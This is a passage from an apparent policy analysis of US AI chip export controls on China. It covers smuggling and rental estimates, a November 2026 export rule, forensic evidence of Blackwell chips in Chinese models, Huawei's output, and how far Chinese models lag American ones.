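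Trade records provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the largest American smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Two countries' records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a free-trade zone, but a difference this large is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand H100 equivalents.

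C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, looked for individual shipments and identified 50, worth $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. This is far less than Epoch AI's total, so either most smuggling doesn't appear in the documents C4ADS used or Epoch AI's total is too high. C4ADS thinks its count is almost certainly too low, because it included only chips that the documents named explicitly.

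The uncertainty greatly affects the ratio of American to Chinese installed compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that the United States had about 16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and that China had made or legally imported about 1.2 million.

| H100 equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 | US advantage in installed compute |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 290,000 | 11 |
| 660,000 | 9 |
| 1.6 million | 6 |

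Under a ratio rule with a target of 8 to 1, officials could license sales if the low estimate were right but not if the high one were.

### The main cases

Nearly nine tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations comes from two cases, and no court has established the amounts in either. In the larger case, the US Justice Department charged several employees of the American server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors say the servers went to a front company that couldn't have stored or used so many and sent most of them on to China. But the indictment specifies an amount only for April and May 2025, when it alleges that $510 million of servers reached China.

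Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's inspections found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, but allows for the possibility that none went to China, because they might be somewhere Nvidia didn't inspect. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, but such ties aren't evidence of where the chips are.

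Cases with stronger evidence are much smaller. In a plea deal over a company called Hao Global, 1,776 H100s were believed to have reached China. In June, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, bound for another Asian country (The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*). Singapore has charged three people with fraud over $390 million of servers that may have gone to China through Malaysia (Fidelity's *Nvidia Chip Flows Under Scrutiny As Malaysia Moves To Tighten Regulations*).

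### Whether legal sales would replace smuggling

Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so few buyers would want them if they could order the same chips from Nvidia. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of chips into China between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking H20 sales there. Demand on the black market seemed to fall when Washington lifted the block, which is some evidence that buyers turn away from smuggled chips when they can buy legally.

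Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China in 2025 alone. In IFP's conservative forecast of B30A sales, China would buy about 2.75 million H100 equivalents in a year, counted at FP8. If those purchases replaced smuggling at the 2025 rate, they would add about 2.3 million to China's supply, which is about a sixth less but still a very large increase.

Whether licensed chips replace smuggled ones matters more when licensed sales are small. Nvidia had probably sold about 120,000 H200s to China by October 2026, only a quarter of the number of chips that smugglers may have brought in during 2025. If every H200 had replaced a smuggled chip, the sales would have added nothing to China's supply. But about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, and a company that wants a Blackwell may not settle for an H200.

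### Renting abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may still be able to rent one in another country. The export rule of October 2023 covered chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The National Law Review (2026) explains that BIS didn't say whether a chip in a Malaysian data centre was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in 2025, it said it wouldn't enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited such rentals. Companies concluded that renting was allowed.

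Chip imports into Southeast Asia grew quickly. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia makes, in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024 (TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025)). According to Breached.company, the property company Jones Lang LaSalle estimated that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had nearly 2,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity, though that includes ordinary data centres. Import figures can't show how many of the chips were kept in the region for Chinese customers, how many were used by other customers and how many were smuggled into China.

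Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports one such rental, in which Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on rented Nvidia chips and bring the models home. The engineers' company had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. Tom's Hardware reports that when Singapore became stricter, the Malaysian data-centre company asked the Chinese company to register a subsidiary in Malaysia instead.

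Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures don't include it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent worldwide, which sets an upper limit on how much Chinese companies could be renting. If they rented even a tenth of those 9 million, they would have more compute from renting than from smuggling, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute.

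The Wall Street Journal reported on one project in Malaysia with 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, costing more than $2.5 billion (Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026)). If the chips are B200s, they have about as much FP8 computing power as 80,000 H100s. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule might cost Nvidia at least $44 billion a year, which also suggests that the rental business is big, although the figure is a guess.

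China can still lose access to chips it rents abroad, unlike chips it has bought. The United States can press a data centre in Malaysia to cut off its Chinese customers, as it is now trying to do.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) says the rule it released in November will stop companies from using rentals abroad to get around export controls. The main duty falls on chip sellers, who need a licence if they know that a data centre outside the United States gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit covers customers from Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to any company whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

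Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H200s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s. That is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import every year without a licence.

BIS counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites networked to work as one system, even if the only link is digital. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting its Chinese business between connected sites. A Chinese developer could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators, which would be useful for serving customers or running small experiments, but not for a large training run.

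If a data centre won't tell a seller how it checks its clients and their owners, BIS will presume that the seller knows about the Chinese customers unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

To reduce smuggling, BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American parents are exempt, though the exporter must report the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

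Another exemption covers some commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media platforms use to choose what to show people (NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*). It could matter a lot to companies like ByteDance, and it will be hard to police, because a company can use a chip to recommend videos and then use it to train a language model later the same day.

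Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have a 90-day period to get a licence, which ends on 17 February 2027. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that wants to buy Rubin chips, but much less so to one that already has the chips it needs.

The weakest part of the rule is BIS's claim that the 2023 rule already prohibited data centres from serving mainly Chinese customers with these chips. That would mean companies broke the law for years by doing what they thought was legal. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "significant but contestable". The new licence requirement seems safer, because it controls the export of a chip according to its use, which BIS has long done.

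BIS's rule doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips in American data centres, because those chips have never been exported. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to restrict China's access to American technology through cloud services, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. BIS may change the rule, since it is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

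Tencent's president complained about the rule, which suggests that Chinese companies relied on renting chips abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the restrictions went against understandings between Trump and Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* notes that this came days before the two leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen, with their trade truce set to expire in January. The timing gave Beijing an opportunity to bargain over the rule.

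### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

On 12 November, four days before BIS released the rule, Will DePue published evidence that Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips. DePue is a former OpenAI researcher who leads a research group named Unemployment Labs. His evidence comes from six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026. Anyone can download the models' weights (the numbers that make up a model).

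Before training, software fills a model with random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. The chip divides this job among many parallel workers. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* repeats DePue's simplified example, in which one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With only 40 workers, the same numbers go to positions 1, 41 and 81. The number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Hopper chips have 132, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell chips with another Nvidia processor, have 152.

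Training changes most of these numbers, but those belonging to symbols that never appear in the training data keep their original values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced the unchanged values, then tested the matches on weights he had left out of the search.

DePue's best evidence is for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A real B300 reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights he selected, exact to the last bit, while an H100 reproduced none. For DeepSeek's older V3 model, the H100 matched all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time.

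These matches are hard to explain by chance, but they may not mean that the models were trained on Blackwell chips. An AMD MI300X can leave the same pattern if its user switches off about half of its processing units. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. A developer could also have generated the starting values on a Blackwell chip and trained the model on other hardware, though it would have had little reason to.

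The weights also don't show where the chips were. *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) points out that Chinese companies are known to rent chips in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia was allowed to sell Blackwells. But a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder. In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining GB300 servers and using others in Thailand (Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*). DePue's evidence makes it more likely that these companies had Blackwells, but it can't show whether they smuggled or rented them.

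DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he hasn't named them. No outside group has yet fully repeated the tests on real chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). It also reports that the latest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Tencent and three other Chinese companies still match Hopper chips, so not every Chinese developer seems to have moved to Blackwell.

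Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* that DePue estimates five of the training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwells in total, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), DePue and his colleagues aren't confident in these numbers, which depend on guesses about how long training took and how efficiently the chips ran. If the numbers are roughly right, either smuggling or renting abroad could have supplied enough chips, since 12,000 is a third of the number reported for ByteDance in Malaysia and a small share of what smugglers may have brought in. It would then be very hard to stop China from training any single model, because even a small leak in the controls would be enough. The controls can still make a difference to experiments and to serving millions of users, which take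 many more chips.

The method may not work for long. It requires public weights, and now that DePue has explained it, a developer could hide the evidence by overwriting the unused values before releasing a model.

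## Whether sales slow China's own chip industry

A Chinese company that buys H200s may cancel an order with Huawei, or it may buy both because it can't get enough of either. Displacement depends on which happens more often. If the United States has ten times China's compute, sales can widen the ratio only if displacement is close to 1, meaning that nearly every imported chip replaces an equivalent one that Chinese factories would have made.

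### Lost orders or a shorter queue

If Huawei lost customers, it would lose both experience and money. Epoch AI says Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies push its chips to their limits and expose faults, which Nvidia then fixes. Chinese developers are starting to do the same for Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek before it released its V4 model in April 2026. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to the model so that Huawei could tune its chips for it. DeepSeek would have had less reason to help Huawei if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

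Huawei expected to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence surveyed 60 Chinese technology executives. Their companies spent 30 per cent of their AI chip budgets on Chinese chips and planned to spend 46 per cent over the next 12 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. If Nvidia could sell freely in China, it would probably win some of that increase.

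Tom's Hardware also credits export controls with most of the recovery of SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, up from 68.1 per cent in early 2023. But that low point came after the first controls, and SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the latest surge came mostly from supporting parts such as power-management chips. Data centres full of Nvidia chips need those parts too, so SMIC's record sales are weak evidence of how imports would affect Huawei.

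Lost orders reduce Chinese output only if nobody else wants the chips, and many buyers currently do. The price of Huawei's 950PR, the version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory, reportedly rose by about 20 per cent after DeepSeek released V4. Huawei executive Eric Xu admitted in September that Chinese demand far exceeded supply and that Huawei could send only small test quantities abroad, according to United Daily News' *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？* (2026). Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* reports that Zhao expects a severe shortage of chipmaking capacity in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. Zhao has a reason to exaggerate the shortage, since SMIC is raising its prices, but Huawei has no obvious reason to say publicly that it can't fill orders.

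Huawei also competes with other companies for SMIC's factories. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe 15 Chinese companies seeking the same production lines. If Alibaba cancelled an order with Huawei, SMIC could use that capacity to make chips for a rival such as Cambricon. Huawei would lose income, but China might make almost as many chips.

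### Lithography, yield and memory

Lithography machines print a chip's circuits by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these, and it can't sell them to China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints finer lines by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly that advantage through 2030.

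China is trying to make its own lithography machines. A Huawei-backed start-up has built a prototype of an advanced deep ultraviolet machine, but analysts think it is years from matching what ASML mass-produces, United Daily News reports. Global Times cites another Chinese company's new "dry" machine, but dry machines print coarser patterns than the immersion machines that SMIC needs for its best chips. Some of SMIC's orders for foreign equipment take more than 24 months to arrive, according to 24 Ore's *SMIC*.

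Yield, the share of dies that work, determines how many usable chips SMIC gets from each wafer. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of dies work when each is 137 square millimetres, the size of a Huawei phone chip. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same calculation gives about 18 per cent for the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies and 35 per cent for the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. Huawei would therefore get about twice as much working silicon from a wafer by making the smaller dies. SMIC doesn't publish its actual yields. It reportedly wants to increase its output of 7- and 5-nanometre wafers fivefold over two years, to 100,000 a month.

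The scarcest part in 2026 is HBM. China's main supplier is the memory maker CXMT, which had only just begun producing it at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT will start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so much of each year's growth reaches Huawei only in the next year. Other Chinese chip designers want the same memory.

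American chip sales wouldn't change any of these limits in the short run. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it has enough memory to build, cancelled orders would shorten its waiting list without reducing its sales.

### Output in 2026 and 2027

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the memory Huawei can get. The compute for each chip in the table is a rough calculation from Epoch AI's specifications.

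| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 | Compute in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The total of 1.5 million chips matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. But the mix of chips is uncertain, and the estimate for smuggled memory is largely a guess.

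Earlier forecasts were mostly lower. A summary of SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) says Huawei's output would fall from 805,000 chips in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026 unless the company obtained smuggled memory or CXMT expanded. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025) gives a median case and a deliberately high one. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites J.P. Morgan and SemiAnalysis for a forecast that Huawei and Cambricon would together produce more than a million chips in 2026.

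| Forecast for Huawei | Chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute in 2026 | Chips in 2027 | Share of Nvidia's compute in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | Under 3% | 2 million | 1% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4% | 4 million | 2% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Under 4% | Not given | About 1%, with Chinese HBM only |

Huawei has done better than McGuire's median case, largely because it found a way to sell a chip without HBM. Its compute is close to 4 per cent of Nvidia's, the figure in his high case. But almost two fifths of its 2026 compute comes from 910Cs, which it can't keep making once its foreign parts run out. In 2027 Huawei will have to replace that compute before its total can grow.

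Epoch AI's 1 per cent figure is probably too low a forecast of Huawei's total output in 2027, because it leaves out chips made with smuggled HBM and chips that use other memory. Chips without HBM provide more than two fifths of Huawei's compute in 2026. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap that later chips will use memory other than HBM, though Huawei could change its plans if the HBM shortage continues.

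IFP expects China's access to compute to grow from 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, including chips rented abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that about 65 per cent of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips. The remaining 3.1 million or so would come from other chips, mostly Chinese. IFP made the forecast before BIS restricted rentals in November, so its figure for American-designed chips may now be too high.

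### Huawei's roadmap and training

Huawei has also moved up the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. The 960PR will follow in the third quarter. Huawei plans to release the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, and says each generation will have roughly double the compute of the last, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. McGuire had expected Huawei to have no chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027, so the new schedule puts Huawei ahead of his forecast.

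Launching a chip earlier doesn't mean Huawei can make more of it. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted supply couldn't keep up at the same event where it announced the earlier launch. DeepSeek alone plans to use at least 160,000 of the 950DT in Inner Mongolia, which is half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Nvidia is also improving its chips quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's best chip has about seven times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's best chip now and will have about 17.5 times next year.

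Huawei's chips are already good enough to run large models for users. Huawei claims that customers have installed more than 1,000 of its large 910C systems, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). At 384 chips each, that would be about 400,000 chips.

Chinese chips are harder to use for training than for serving users. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Huawei had more success, and in 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. This shows that large training runs are possible on Chinese hardware, but Huawei knows its own chips better than any customer does. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*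 predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. If so, Nvidia would win training orders more easily than orders for chips to serve users.

### How Beijing treated American chips

Chinese officials have repeatedly stopped companies from buying chips that Washington had approved. In August 2025 they told companies to stop buying the H20, citing security concerns. Nvidia, which had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of them, stopped production, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. IFP says regulators also banned imports of the RTX 6000D, another slowed-down Nvidia chip.

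McGuire thought Beijing's H20 ban was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That was a reasonable guess in December 2025, since Chinese companies were short of compute and Washington had just offered them the much faster H200. But Beijing then restricted the H200 too. Within days of the American rule in January 2026, customs officials told shipping agents that the H200 was "not permitted" to enter China. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless absolutely necessary, as Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* reports. Protecting Huawei is now the simpler explanation, though Beijing may still have been holding out for Blackwell chips.

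The government later let some chips in. In July officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. Total approvals may be fewer than 200,000. Officials wanted the companies to give priority to Chinese chips for serving users, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. This division makes sense for Beijing because companies can use Nvidia chips for training, which Huawei's chips do badly, while the rest of the market is kept for Huawei.

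Companies still wanted the roughly 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, compared with Nvidia's reported price of about $27,000 per chip. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia chip that meets the export rules, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

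An American offer therefore doesn't determine how many chips reach China, and Beijing can limit displacement by stopping imports whenever Huawei needs customers. Beijing could also require each H200 buyer to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips, as in a proposal that Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes. Under that rule, imports could leave sales of Chinese chips unchanged or even increase them.

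### What earlier controls did

CSIS's *Export Controls* says the controls led China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency, but doesn't test the claim. Much of the drive came before the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022, so the controls can't have caused that part. China set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, set targets for making key components at home. Investors founded CXMT in 2016, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018.

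Earlier American restrictions had mixed results. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. A year later China took first place with a different machine, Sunway TaihuLight, built on Chinese processors. Chinese engineers had already been developing that line of processors for years, so TaihuLight is weak evidence that denial backfires, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Tianhe-2 is a better test. Its owners kept the Intel main processors but replaced the Intel accelerators, the chips that did most of the arithmetic, with Chinese ones. The upgraded machine appeared in the world rankings in 2018, about three years after the ban. The ban probably sped up work on a substitute, but it also delayed the upgrade.

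Huawei's phones are the closest parallel, because the same companies are involved. In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, which ended production of the first Ascend chip and Huawei's best phone chips. SMIC gained a large customer that had previously used TSMC. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, but TSMC had made 5-nanometre chips for it three years earlier. The ban moved production to China and set Huawei back by several years.

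The controls since 2022 seem to be having the same two effects. Restricting finished chips gives Huawei customers, and restricting chipmaking equipment limits how many chips it can supply. Selling Nvidia chips would remove much of the first effect and leave the second in place. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, quotes observers who say China's move to domestic chips is irreversible whatever Washington does. If they are right, sales would do little to stop that move, but the newspaper has an obvious reason to promote this view.

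### How much displacement to expect

In the short run, the highest plausible displacement would occur if Chinese companies had fixed budgets and Huawei had chips to spare, because any money spent on H200s would then come out of spending on Huawei's chips. By IFP's figures, an H200 provides about 16 per cent more computing power per dollar than a 910C, so each H200 would displace Chinese chips with about 86 per cent of its computing power. DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C performs only 60 per cent as well as an H100, compared with about 80 per cent on paper, so buyers would gain more from H200s than the specifications suggest.

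In 2026 Huawei has no chips to spare, and Chinese companies would probably spend more if they could buy more chips. Displacement this year and next is therefore probably between 0 and 0.1. The upper figure is a rough allowance for lost Huawei orders that no other buyer would replace. If China imported the 3.4 million chips that companies requested, displacement could not exceed about 0.26, even if Huawei stopped making AI chips altogether.

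Over five years imports could do more damage, because Huawei and its suppliers would have less income and less reason to build factories. Chinese companies also have more market share to lose over that period, as Morgan Stanley expects them to hold 86 per cent of their home market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025.

Suppose Chinese companies make chips worth 1 million H200s in the first year and, without imports, increase output by 60 per cent a year. They would make about 15.8 million in five years. Now suppose China imports 3 million H200s a year, and this slows the growth of its own industry:

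| Growth in Chinese output with imports | Chinese output lost over five years | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 2.6 million | 0.17 |
| 40% a year | 4.9 million | 0.32 |
| 20% a year | 8.4 million | 0.56 |

These growth rates are assumptions. Displacement could reach 1 if Chinese output would otherwise double every year and imports cut that growth to 60 per cent a year. Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for 2030 requires roughly that doubling. For displacement to get that high, Beijing would have to keep letting in millions of American chips while its own industry fell far behind its plans, and its behaviour since August 2025 suggests it wouldn't. No one has measured displacement, but a range of 0.1 to 0.5 over five years or more fits the evidence better. The upper half of that range depends on Beijing putting its AI companies' need for compute ahead of Huawei's need for customers.

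## How far more chips lead to better models

American chips would probably add to China's compute, because they seem unlikely to displace an equal amount of Chinese production. But Chinese models wouldn't improve in the same proportion. Each increase in compute improves a model less than the one before, and Chinese developers already come closer to matching American models than one would expect from their supply of chips.

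### What compute buys

A well-known scaling law, Chinchilla, comes from experiments that Google's DeepMind laboratory ran in 2022. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model guesses the next piece of a text. If a developer picks the best model size for its budget, the law works out at roughly:

loss = 1.69 + 0.155 / (C / 10²⁵)^0.154

A model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, never falls below 1.69, because nobody can guess every word of a text. With 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, loss is about 1.845. Ten times as much compute lowers it to 1.799, and a hundred times as much lowers it to 1.766. The second tenfold increase requires ten times as much additional compute as the first, but reduces loss by about 30 per cent less.

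A small improvement can still matter a lot in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake 37 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent, it will do so 61 per cent of the time. The gains in useful work from more chips may therefore shrink more slowly than the improvements in loss.

The Chinchilla law covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. In post-training, the developer has the model practise tasks and rewards good answers. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5 to 55 per cent.

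Much of a developer's compute goes into experiments. Phillips-Robins writes that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for research rather than for training and running its public models. A company with fewer chips can test fewer ideas, so it finds improvements later. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, says that having few chips also makes it harder for Chinese companies to recruit researchers from the United States.

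Extra compute can also improve a finished model's answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better when they can write more. But the extra writing only helps a model that can make use of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) to carry out a simulated 32-step cyberattack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled.

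### From a compute ratio to months

If the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold a year, the formula gives a lag of about 17 months for a compute ratio of 10 and about 10 months for a ratio of 4.

In the earlier example that begins 2026 with an installed ratio of 10, the ratio ends the year at about 16 without sales and about 5.4 with conservative sales of the B30A. The same formula converts those ratios to lags of roughly 21 and 13 months. One year of sales on that scale would shorten the lag in compute by about eight months.

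It would shorten the capability lag by eight months only if Chinese developers used the same methods as American ones, put the same share of their compute into better models and copied nothing. None of these conditions holds, and the measured lags are much shorter than 17 months.

### Measured lags

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. Every model to top the index since 2023 has been American. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, runs its own tests on Chinese models, including some tests it has never published. It has evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Britain's AISI tested the same two models, on hacking tasks only, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

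| Measured by | Chinese models | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best at each date since 2023 | General | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI | Both | Cyber | 4 to 7 |

Differences of a month or two between these figures mean little. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, a score of 144.6, with a margin of error from 141.0 to 147.2. It also finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range covers about five months of progress.

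Most of these figures also show Chinese developers at their best, because they describe a model on the day it came out, and the lag then grows until the next release. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked third in the world on testing company Artificial Analysis's index. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

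The latest evidence suggests that the lag is growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that hurt Chinese models, so part of the difference may not be new. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and itself projects a lag of up to nine months.

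All these lags are measured from public releases, so a company that tests its best model privately for several months is further ahead than it seems.

### Open models and Chinese models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but people can use a closed one only through its owner's service. Most of the best Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, although OpenAI has released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as a service. The gap between open and closed models is therefore not exactly the gap between China and the United States, though people often treat them as the same.

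Epoch AI (2026) finds that open models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. The seven-month average for China's lag covers a longer period and compares countries, so the two figures don't show that the lag has shrunk. AISI's figure of four to seven months also compares open models with closed ones, and is relevant to China only because both of the open models were Chinese.

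But if the best open model is Chinese, a short lag for open models means a short lag for China, because the best Chinese model is at least as good as that one. CAISI thinks GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the best open model when it came out, so China was then probably no further behind on any one test than open models were.

Epoch AI also puts the open-model gap at 8 points, which at 14 points a year would be about seven months rather than four. The two figures probably differ because progress comes in jumps. A strong new American model immediately widens the gap in points, but the lag in months depends on how long ago American models passed the open model's current score.

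### Why some tests show almost no gap

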